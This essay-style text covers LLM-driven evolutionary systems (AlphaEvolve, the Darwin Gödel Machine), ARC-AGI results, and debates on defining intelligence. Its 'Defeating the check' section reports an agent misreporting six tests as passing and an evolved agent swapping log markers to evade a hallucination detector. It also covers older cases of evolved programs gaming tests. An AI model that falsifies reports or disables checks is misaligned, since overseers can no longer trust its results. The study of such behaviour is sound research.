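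Google DeepMind announced the best-known system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Its scoring and selection resemble Lawrence Fogel's, but its variations come from a model trained on a vast amount of human writing about programming and mathematics. It is therefore hard to tell how much evolution contributes to the system's successes.

### How AlphaEvolve works

According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluation function, which runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats five steps:

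1. Draw a parent program and some other earlier programs from an archive.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. The user can add equations, research papers or hints.
3. Have a language model propose an edit to the parent. One Gemini model supplies many quick suggestions and a larger one supplies fewer, better ones.
4. Apply the edit and run the evaluation function on the result, starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail early.
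5. Store the new program in the archive with its scores.

Selection happens mainly in the first step, which favours programs that scored well. The archive also preserves variety by combining two older techniques. One keeps the best program of each of several types, and the other divides the population into partly separate islands.

The model learns from earlier attempts only through the programs and scores in its prompt. Novikov and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels 86 per cent of pictures correctly. The model proposes a larger network and a standard method for preventing overfitting, which a competent engineer would probably try first. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code using thousands of model outputs, whereas DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, needed millions to evolve functions of 10 to 20 lines.

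### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice, first to the four blocks of a 4×4 matrix and then inside each block, takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve led to a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

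The system found this method indirectly, by evolving programs that search numerically for multiplication methods. Each program's score depended on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it got there from different random starts. The first program was a standard optimiser. Across 15 mutations, the model changed the optimiser, added random noise to widen the search, and added a penalty that pushed the coefficients towards whole and half numbers. The researchers had asked for near-whole numbers in the prompt, so the penalty was partly their idea.

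Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied recursively, to blocks within blocks. Multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices takes six levels of recursion, so it needs 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, about 12 per cent fewer. Recursion also answers an objection that critics soon raised. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that Waksman published a method in 1970 that needs only 46 multiplications. That method can't be used recursively, because it assumes that a × b equals b × a, which is not generally true of blocks. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge such methods in a footnote.

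A second objection in the same post is harder to answer. By the post's count, AlphaEvolve's method uses 1,264 additions and Strassen's uses 318, before any attempt to reduce either number. A method with fewer multiplications but about four times as many additions may well run slower.

Mathematicians improved on the result within weeks. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) removed the need for complex numbers, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gave a version that loses less precision. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) used a different search, stepping from one known method to a neighbouring one, and improved the record for about thirty other matrix sizes. It is still unknown whether 47 multiplications are enough for complex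 4×4 matrices, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets this as a challenge problem.

DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Some of the gains were tiny. In Paul Erdős's problem about overlapping sets, the bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In the kissing-number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, the record for 11 dimensions rose from 592 to 593.

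### The data-centre rule

The data-centre result is easier to understand, because the evolved program is one line of arithmetic. Google's scheduler has to decide which machine gets each new job. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are half idle, the idle capacity is stranded. The evolved rule gives each machine a priority:

priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job would use 20 per cent of each on one machine, and 10 per cent of the free processor capacity and 40 per cent of the free memory on another. The first machine scores −2.4 and the second −4.75, so the job goes to the first. The last two terms penalise imbalance between the two shares, which strands capacity.

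AlphaEvolve evolved this rule from the one already in use, using a simulator of Google's data centres to evaluate candidates. After Google adopted it, the rule recovered a measured average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini models thus helped to shorten Gemini's training, but engineers had chosen running time as the objective.

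People also have to revise the goal after first writing it down. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that subject experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. It seems normal for the first version of the fitness function to be wrong.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program the user gives it, but its own evolutionary loop stays as DeepMind wrote it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved a coding agent that edits its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested the changes instead.

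The first agent was a small Python program built around a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each round began by picking a parent at random from an archive, favoring agents that had scored well and had few offspring. A language model proposed one new feature based on the parent's test logs, and the parent added it to its own code. About half of the new agents could still edit code, and these joined the archive. Agents that did well on a first batch of ten tasks were tested on larger batches.

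After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its test tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Useful changes let the best agents view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task before choosing one.

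Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which of them mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad change handicapped every later one, and the system hardly improved. In the full system, the line of descent that led to the best agent twice passed through agents that scored worse than their parents, so a rule of keeping only the best would have ended that line.

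The evidence for self-modification is weaker. In a version where the original agent made every change, and so never got better at making them, the score still rose from 20 to 39 per cent, nearly two thirds of the full system's gain. On Polyglot, the full system solved five more of the 50 tasks than that version did. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the difference is probably not all noise, but it is limited evidence that the system gets better at improving itself.

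Choosing the best of many agents on a small test also inflates the winner's score. The best Polyglot agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used to select it and 30.7 per cent on the full set, while the first agent scored about 14 per cent on both. The gains do not always carry over to other models either. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the first agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot, which had used OpenAI's o3-mini for its tests, improved the scores of two Claude models by little more than one point. This agent seems to have adapted to o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues count the result as evidence that the improvements generalise.

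### The flawed benchmark

Faults in the benchmark also make the SWE-bench figures less reliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these (about 82 tasks, out of 500 in the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

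This undermines the absolute scores more than the comparison between them. A test that rejects correct solutions lowers the scores of the first agent and its descendants alike. They also used the same fixed model, so any solution it had memorised was available to all of them. Better tools may still have helped the model reproduce memorised solutions, in which case part of the rise from 20 to 50 per cent would not reflect greater skill at repairing software. But the score also roughly doubled on Polyglot, which is less likely to have been in the training data, so the improvement is probably real. The 50 per cent score is still not a reliable estimate of the share of ordinary software faults the agent could fix.

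### What selection adds to a language model

A language model can write a good program without any evolution. To find out what selection contributes, researchers have to compare the evolutionary system with the same model making many independent attempts on the same budget.

Novikov and colleagues made such a comparison by having the model edit the same starting program again and again, without building on earlier results. This did clearly worse than the full system on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. Using only a small language model also did worse on matrix multiplication, so both evolution and the larger model contribute.

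The most careful outside test suggests that selection contributes much less. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, with help from one of its developers. They compared it with two simple methods. The first asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, each time showing the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that ran without error, regardless of score. Each method had a budget of $20 for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper.

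Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. Four of the problems show how varied the results were:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve (published) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
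| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so small differences are weak evidence. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert hints, and either could explain its lead on the last two problems. Other designs may also use selection better. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems under matched budgets.

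Ashby's arithmetic may reconcile these results. Without keeping partial successes, his thousand variables would have taken an astronomically long time to set correctly, because a single attempt had almost no chance of getting all of them right. If a language model can write a nearly optimal program in one attempt, there are few partial successes to keep, and repeated sampling works as well as selection. Selection should matter more when a solution needs many improvements that build on each other, as the 15 mutations behind the matrix result apparently did. This explanation fits both studies, but nobody seems to have tested it directly by varying how many steps a problem requires.

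The way people stated the problem and the hints they gave made more difference than the choice of method. For the uncertainty inequality, a problem in mathematical analysis, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem to cover a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 at the same cost. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs when the prompt included an expert's hints, and in one of three runs without them.

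They also tested systems that evolve agents, but not the Darwin Gödel Machine. On competition mathematics, the evolved designs did worse than the simple handwritten rule of asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The evolved designs had won partly by luck on small, noisy tests.

So most of the ability in these systems seems to come from the trained model and the human statement of the problem. Selection discards failures and sometimes accumulates successes that the model would not reach in one attempt. Training is also adaptation, so a defender of the identity claim can fairly call the whole system adaptive. But the model adapted to a record of human work, whereas Blondie24's networks began with random weights. AlphaEvolve's successes are therefore little evidence of what adaptation can achieve without people to learn from.

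### Successors that change more of themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept the language model fixed, along with the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit its procedure for making changes, and it improves in more than one field.

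AlphaEvolve has become a commercial product. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a limited release to Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and AlphaEvolve became generally available in July 2026.

These systems can change more of how they work than the Fogels' systems could, but this does not by itself give them new goals. An agent that rewrites its tools, or even its method of rewriting, still keeps the versions that do better on tasks somebody chose.

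### Defeating the check

One experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine had an unwanted outcome. When Claude's input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues used the system to evolve agents that would not do this.

To detect the fault automatically, Zhang and colleagues relied on special markers that the agent's code inserted into the log whenever it really used a tool. If the same markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding this and up to one more for using tools properly. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

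Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as deleting invented tool results from the model's text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its line of descent. It had replaced the markers the check relied on with a different log format, so the model could go on inventing results undetected.

Evolved programs have exploited faulty tests for decades. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune (also a senior author on the Darwin Gödel Machine paper) and many colleagues collected examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, a system for repairing software scored programs by comparing their output with files of correct answers. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores. In another, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster by testing each mutant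 in a separate environment and removing the fast ones. The organisms evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test environment's inputs, but they kept copying quickly everywhere else.

The organisms were short programs with no representation of Ofria or his purpose. Random variation produced the behaviour, and selection kept it because it scored well. Although we would call the same behaviour sabotage and deception in a person, a perfect score obtained by defeating the check is therefore not enough to show agency.

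The marker case differs from random mutation in one respect, because a language model wrote the edit after being told not to make it. The model may have been trying to disable the check, but the evidence is mixed. It could not see the checking code, and its comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a structured format, which a programmer might make for tidiness. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating happened more often when the agents could see the checking code, which suggests that the model does sometimes use what it knows about a test to get round it. A further test would be to give the model the same code and the same visible check, with no mention of a score, and count how often it still disables the check.

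Even deliberate cheating would not show that a new goal had appeared. The best prediction is that the evolved agents will raise their scores, and Zhang and colleagues wrote the scoring rule. They wanted honest reports of tool use but rewarded the absence of markers in a text. In AlphaEvolve, the archive of programs adapted while the model stayed fixed, and the user also supplied the goal, in the evaluation function. Neither system has so far shown a drive that its scoring rule does not explain. An agent that kept disabling checks in later tasks, where doing so earned it nothing, would be much better evidence of such a drive.

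## NARS and the ARC tests: adaptation as a definition and as a measure

The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine repairs software with a fixed language model and a fixed set of tools. A score on a set of tasks is enough to measure intelligence if we define it as the ability to get results, but if we define it as the capacity to adapt, we also need to know whether the agent can get better at something new and how much help it needs. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has built a reasoning system, NARS, around the idea that intelligence is adaptation. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, built a test, the ARC puzzles, around a similar idea. Since 2025, AI systems have gone from failing the harder versions almost completely to solving most of them.

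### Wang's definition

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He first published this definition in 1995.

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* applies the same four standards from Carnap that Chen later used. A definition should be close to ordinary usage, which means it must fit a normal human being, allow for animals and machines, and exclude a program that only sorts a list. It should be exact, so it should not rely on words such as "mind" or "thinking", which are just as hard to define. It should be fruitful, so that an engineer can tell from it which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore. And it should be simple, because a simple concept is easier to use.

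A system has insufficient knowledge if it has no procedure that reliably solves the problem it faces. It has insufficient resources if it has a procedure but lacks the time or memory to run it. In chess, a player could in principle search every possible game, but nobody has the time. Wang describes these conditions with three requirements. The system is finite, so it has to manage its memory and computing time. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. And it is open, meaning nobody restricts in advance what it may encounter or what people may ask of it.

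Wang also uses "adaptation" more narrowly than most people do, to mean changes within one system's lifetime that depend on its own experience. This excludes evolution, in which variations arise without regard to experience. The Fogels' population of finite-state machines would therefore not be intelligent by Wang's definition, although it was by theirs. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang's online book, treats evolution and intelligence as two separate forms of adaptation.

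Adaptation in Wang's sense is also an attempt, which can fail. A system that adjusts to its past experience has adapted even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. Chen explains this as a matter of effort rather than outcome, and considers Wang's definition one of the closest to a consensus among researchers. The usual sense of adaptation requires success. Wang has a good reason to drop this requirement, since otherwise we couldn't tell whether a system was intelligent until we knew how its future went. But dropping it means that performance alone can't show that a system is intelligent.

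Wang contrasts intelligence with having a fixed ability, which we call instinct in animals and computation in machines. He thinks a fixed procedure is better when the surroundings never change, because it uses fewer resources and is more reliable. When they change chaotically, nothing works. Intelligence is useful in between, where the past is some guide to the future.

### How NARS weighs evidence

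Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, shows what the definition requires of an engineer. Ordinary logic starts from axioms, statements taken as true, and derives further truths from them. A system that is open to any new experience can't have axioms about the world, because any belief might turn out to be wrong. NARS therefore attaches two numbers to each belief to record how far experience supports it. Wang's 2013 book *Non-Axiomatic Logic* gives the formulas:

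f = w⁺/w and c = w/(w + k)

Here w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ is the amount that supports the belief. The frequency f is w⁺ as a share of w. The confidence c measures how large w is relative to a constant k that the designer chooses.

Suppose NARS has the belief that swans are white and has observed four swans, three of them white. With k = 1, the frequency is 3/4 = 0.75 and the confidence is 4/5 = 0.8. One more swan will bring the frequency down to 3/5 or up to 4/5, and the width of that range, 0.2, is 1 minus the confidence. If the system had observed 400 swans, 300 of them white, the frequency would still be 0.75, but the confidence would be about 0.998, and one more swan would hardly change the frequency.

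When new evidence arrives from a separate source, NARS adds it to the existing evidence. If another observer reports six swans, only one of them white, the total becomes four white swans out of ten. The frequency falls to 0.4, while the confidence rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two observers had seen some of the same swans, adding their reports would count those birds twice. To avoid this, NARS records the evidence behind each belief, and when two records overlap, it keeps the belief with the higher confidence instead of combining the two.

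NARS also calculates how much support an inference gives to its conclusion. Suppose it has the beliefs that swans are birds and that swans swim, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. It can infer that birds swim, but it counts this evidence as only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of one observation, which gives the conclusion a confidence of 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. When k = 1, a single example can never give a generalisation a confidence above 0.5, so NARS can generalise from little evidence, but new evidence can easily overturn the result.

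Wang understates what probability theory can do when he says that this differs in principle from it, on the grounds that probability theory expresses the probability of a statement as a single number. A statistician can also count the white and non-white swans, and so tell three out of four from 300 out of 400. NARS is more distinctive in how it handles limited resources. It has many tasks at once and can't finish reasoning about any of them, so it divides its time according to priorities that change with experience. It also forgets things, and its beliefs may contradict one another until it happens to compare them. If someone asks the same question twice, it may reason differently and reach a different answer.

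NARS still has a good deal of built-in structure. Its grammar, inference rules and method of sharing out time are mostly fixed, while its beliefs, skills and many of its goals come from experience. Ashby divided fixed from changeable parts in much the same way.

### What the commentators objected to

In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which had published Wang's article, printed a series of commentaries on it. Several commentators praised the definition, but they disagreed about what it left out.

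Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, thought that success at tasks should count for more. They described two kinds of intelligent system that Wang's definition might miss. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many back-up methods that it rarely lacks anything it needs. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, by the sun's position, by polarised light on overcast days, and by tracking their own speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" does brilliant work only under favourable conditions, like a composer who writes magnificent symphonies but can't reliably feed himself. They added that most of us are Fragile Geniuses, because we would struggle to find food or shelter without the culture around us.

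The expert bee is the stronger of Crosby and Shevlin's two examples. Wang can say that the composer adapts very well within music, where no known procedure produces a great symphony. A bee that always has a working method is harder to fit into his definition, unless we attribute its cleverness to evolution, which Wang has excluded. He can reply that bees also learn, since they must memorise the landmarks around their own hive. But then the bee is intelligent because it learns, whereas Crosby and Shevlin were impressed by how well it navigates.

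Peter Stone, a robotics and machine learning researcher at the University of Texas, doubts that the field needs a single definition. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), he accepts Wang's as "a" definition but not "the" definition, and prefers a broad one that covers many kinds of research. He also argues that Wang's definition falls short of Wang's own standard of exactness, because readers need two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "adapt" and "insufficient" mean. This seems right, although the explanation itself is fairly precise.

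Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, thought Wang's definition the most important one so far but wanted to narrow the word "adaptation". Sand adapts to the shape of a bucket, and species adapt by natural selection, but neither process resembles figuring out a problem. Thórisson therefore required that the system itself, or someone else, be able to place arbitrary constraints on how it adapts. For example, a person can do the dishes before noon, without breaking any, or both, but natural selection can't be given such constraints.

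His amendment separates intelligence from natural evolution, but less clearly from evolutionary computation. An engineer can put almost any constraint into a fitness function, as AlphaEvolve's users do. Such a system can't invent the constraints itself. Thórisson regards a closely related ability, the freedom to define, compare and change goals, as a hallmark of general intelligence. If the definition required that freedom, the claim that intelligent machines will set their own goals would be partly true by definition. His wording avoids this by also allowing the constraints to come from "someone/something else".

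Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang defines only intelligence and ignores the word "artificial". Rapaport would define AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable, where cognition includes perception, language, memory, emotion and much else. He also disputes Wang's contrast between intelligence and computation, since NARS runs on a computer and therefore follows algorithms. Wang answers that algorithms govern each small step, but the route through a whole problem depends on the system's history and may never occur again. Rapaport replies that AI researchers have always used heuristics, which are algorithms that find a good enough solution, and that nobody claimed a single algorithm must do everything.

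Rapaport seems to have the stronger argument on this point. A program whose memory changes will respond differently to the same question, but it is still computing. Wang usefully distinguishes systems whose experience changes how they solve problems from those whose experience does not, and he can do so without claiming that intelligence is something other than computation.

### An expert that has stopped learning

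Wang did not change his view of how much task success matters. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) writes S(t) for how well a system solves problems at time t, which he calls skill or expertise, and S′(t) for how fast this is changing, which he calls intelligence. For an ordinary program, S′(t) is zero. For a typical machine-learning system, it is positive during training and then falls towards zero as the system settles into a fixed way of responding. A system such as NARS never has to stop learning.

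It follows that an expert system that no longer learns has no intelligence, however well it performs. The finished Blondie24 network, for example, would have none. Many people will find this absurd, but Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, make it sound more reasonable with examples such as calculators and search engines. These outperform any human at their own tasks, but few people take this as a sign of general intelligence. We seem to treat a machine's performance as evidence of intelligence only when we believe it could also cope with something different.

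Wang explains the intuition historically. Babies begin with similar skills, so if one ten-year-old knows much more than another, she has probably learned faster. The original intelligence quotient was a child's mental age divided by her actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who knew as much as an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. High skill is therefore decent evidence of fast learning in people, but not in machines, because an engineer can build in the skill from the start.

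This is a good argument against inferring intelligence from a single score, but a less convincing reason to equate intelligence with the rate of improvement. Suppose a beginner's score at a game rises from 20 to 60 in a year, while a master's rises from 95 to 96. The beginner has improved forty times as much, but we would not call him forty times as intelligent. To address this, Wang proposes testing learning on tasks that depend as little as possible on any particular field, so that the master's head start matters less. The comparison then depends on which tasks the tester chooses. Wang accepts this because he thinks each test provides some evidence but none is conclusive.

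Rapaport credits Daniel Schlegel with the point that Wang defines intelligence as a capacity, which a system can have without using. A surgeon who does a routine operation from habit is still intelligent, because she could learn if something unexpected happened. The hard consequence applies only to systems that have lost the ability to learn, not to those that have nothing new to learn. If the choice were only about words, I would call the systems that can no longer learn "expert" and leave the disagreement there. But people who want to forecast what a machine will do in new surroundings need to know whether it can still learn.

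### Legg and Hutter's measure of achievement

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known measure of intelligence as achievement. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes Wang's definition and the AI researcher Roger Schank's very short one, "getting better over time". Their own makes no mention of improvement. According to *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

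Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

The agent π is a rule that chooses each action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. Each μ is an environment, which responds to actions with observations and rewards. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe, and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra digit in its shortest program.

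Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions one, two and three digits long and weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earned the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others would score 0.5. An agent that earned half the reward in all three would score about 0.44. Succeeding in more environments raises the score, but the simplest one has so much weight that the first agent scores higher.

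Learning affects the score only indirectly. The agent isn't told which environment it is in, so to do well in many environments it must usually find out where it is and adjust. But two agents that earn the same reward get the same score, whatever they knew beforehand. The environment also sets the goal, through the reward, so the formula doesn't apply to an agent that invents its own goals.

Unlike Wang's definition, the measure is exact, but nobody can calculate it. No program can find K(μ) for every environment, and the sum has infinitely many terms. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure the descriptions. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that an unlucky choice of language can make even AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, behave very badly.

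Wang's main objection to AIXI is that it has unlimited computing power. Legg and Hutter thought that adding resource limits to the definition would be "either superfluous, or wrong", because we don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. Wang replies that every intelligence test has a time limit, and that nobody admires a person for trying every possibility in turn. His reply is persuasive for any definition meant to guide engineers. He also complains that an AIXI agent can change only its rewards and not its environment. This seems mistaken, because the agent's actions can change the state of the environment. Only the rules stay the same, as they presumably do in physics.

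### Chollet's measure of efficiency

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) accepts that skill is what we can observe, but objects that developers can buy it. With enough practice data, or enough hand-written rules, a developer can reach almost any level of performance on a known task without making a system that could handle a different one. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking account of three things. Priors are what the system has before it starts. Experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from anything it has practised. Roughly,

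intelligence ≈ the average over tasks of generalisation difficulty/(priors + experience)

for systems that reach the same level of skill. Suppose two programs learn a new game equally well, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One then needs 90 units of experience and the other needs 10. The totals are 100 and 20, so the second program is five times as efficient. In the full version Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of programs, as Legg and Hutter do, so nobody can compute his measure exactly either.

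*Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) notes that "adapt" may not mean the same thing to Chollet and to Wang. A system that makes a reasonable adjustment and still does badly has adapted in Wang's sense, but it gets no credit on Chollet's measure because it has not acquired the skill. Still, both deny that a high score by itself shows intelligence, and both care about limited means. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, starts from this common ground. He defines general intelligence as adaptation to open environments with limited resources "according to certain principles", and treats the disputes as being about what those principles are.

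### A puzzle from ARC-AGI-1

To turn his definition into a test, Chollet had to control for the knowledge that people and machines bring to it. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which researchers now call ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles that require no language or specialist learning. They rely only on ideas that young children have, such as that objects persist, things can be counted and shapes can be symmetrical. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input.

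Here is one example from a puzzle in the public training set. A hash sign stands for a coloured square and a dot for a black one. The gaps in the larger grid are only there to make it easier to read.

```
Input      Output
. # #      . . .  . # #  . # #
# # #      . . .  # # #  # # #
. # #      . . .  . # #  . # #

           . # #  . # #  . # #
           # # #  # # #  # # #
           . # #  . # #  . # #

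           . . .  . # #  . # #
           . . .  # # #  # # #
           . . .  . # #  . # #
```

The output is three times as wide and three times as high, so a solver might first guess that the rule enlarges the picture. But then every coloured square would become a solid block of nine, and the blocks here contain black squares. Each block is in fact a copy of the whole input. A copy appears wherever the input has a coloured square, and an empty block appears wherever it has a black one. The rule gives this answer for the test grid:

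```
Input      Answer
# . #      # . #  . . .  # . #
# . #      # . #  . . .  # . #
# # .      # # .  . . .  # # .
```

           # . #  . . .  # . #
           # . #  . . .  # . #
           # # .  . . .  # # .

           # . #  # . #  . . .
           # . #  # . #  . . .
           # # .  # # .  . . .
```

Most people see the rule in under a minute, and a programmer who knows it can code it in a few lines. The hard part is finding the rule from a few examples. Every puzzle has a different rule, so learning this one does little to help a program with the next.

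ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the same format but has harder puzzles, which often combine several rules or make a rule depend on the context. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the still pictures with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out how each game operates and what counts as winning by pressing buttons. The score accounts for how many actions the player uses compared with people, so a machine gains little by trying everything until something works. People can solve all of the games.

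In his 2022 paper on measurement, Wang wrote that Chollet's definition overlaps with his own, but that the original ARC puzzles are too narrow for NARS because they are entirely visual. He preferred the Bongard problems, an older set of puzzles, though they are visual too. He may be right that ARC is narrow, but he also holds that systems built on very different ideas of intelligence have no meaningful common test. That makes it hard for any result to count against NARS, whereas results on Chollet's tests could prove sceptics or enthusiasts wrong.

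### How quickly the scores rose

For several years AI systems did badly on the ARC tests. The winner of a public contest in 2020 solved about 20 per cent of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and the language model GPT-3 solved none when asked directly. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with far more computing power. When Chollet and colleagues described ARC-AGI-2 in a May 2025 paper, o3 scored only 3.0 per cent on it. The later figures in the table come from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, except for the last ARC-AGI-2 score, which comes from OpenAI's own table in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

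| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% (contest winner, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

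The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from the same day but from different harnesses. A harness is the program that connects a model to the test, passes it the state of the game and controls which of its earlier moves the model can see. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison because it works the same way for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its input.

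So the harness accounts for 37 percentage points. Since better management of the model's notes made such a difference, it seems more accurate to say that the model and harness adapt together than to credit the model alone. The lower figure is still remarkable, since the best model six months earlier had scored 0.5 per cent.

### Why ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence

OpenAI says Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", but ARC Prize says that it is not claiming Astra is an artificial general intelligence. Chollet took the same position about o3 in 2024, writing that passing ARC-AGI is not the same as achieving general intelligence and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. In his view, general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can make up new tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. A high score on one test doesn't show whether the next one will be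 hard for machines, as ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 both were at first.

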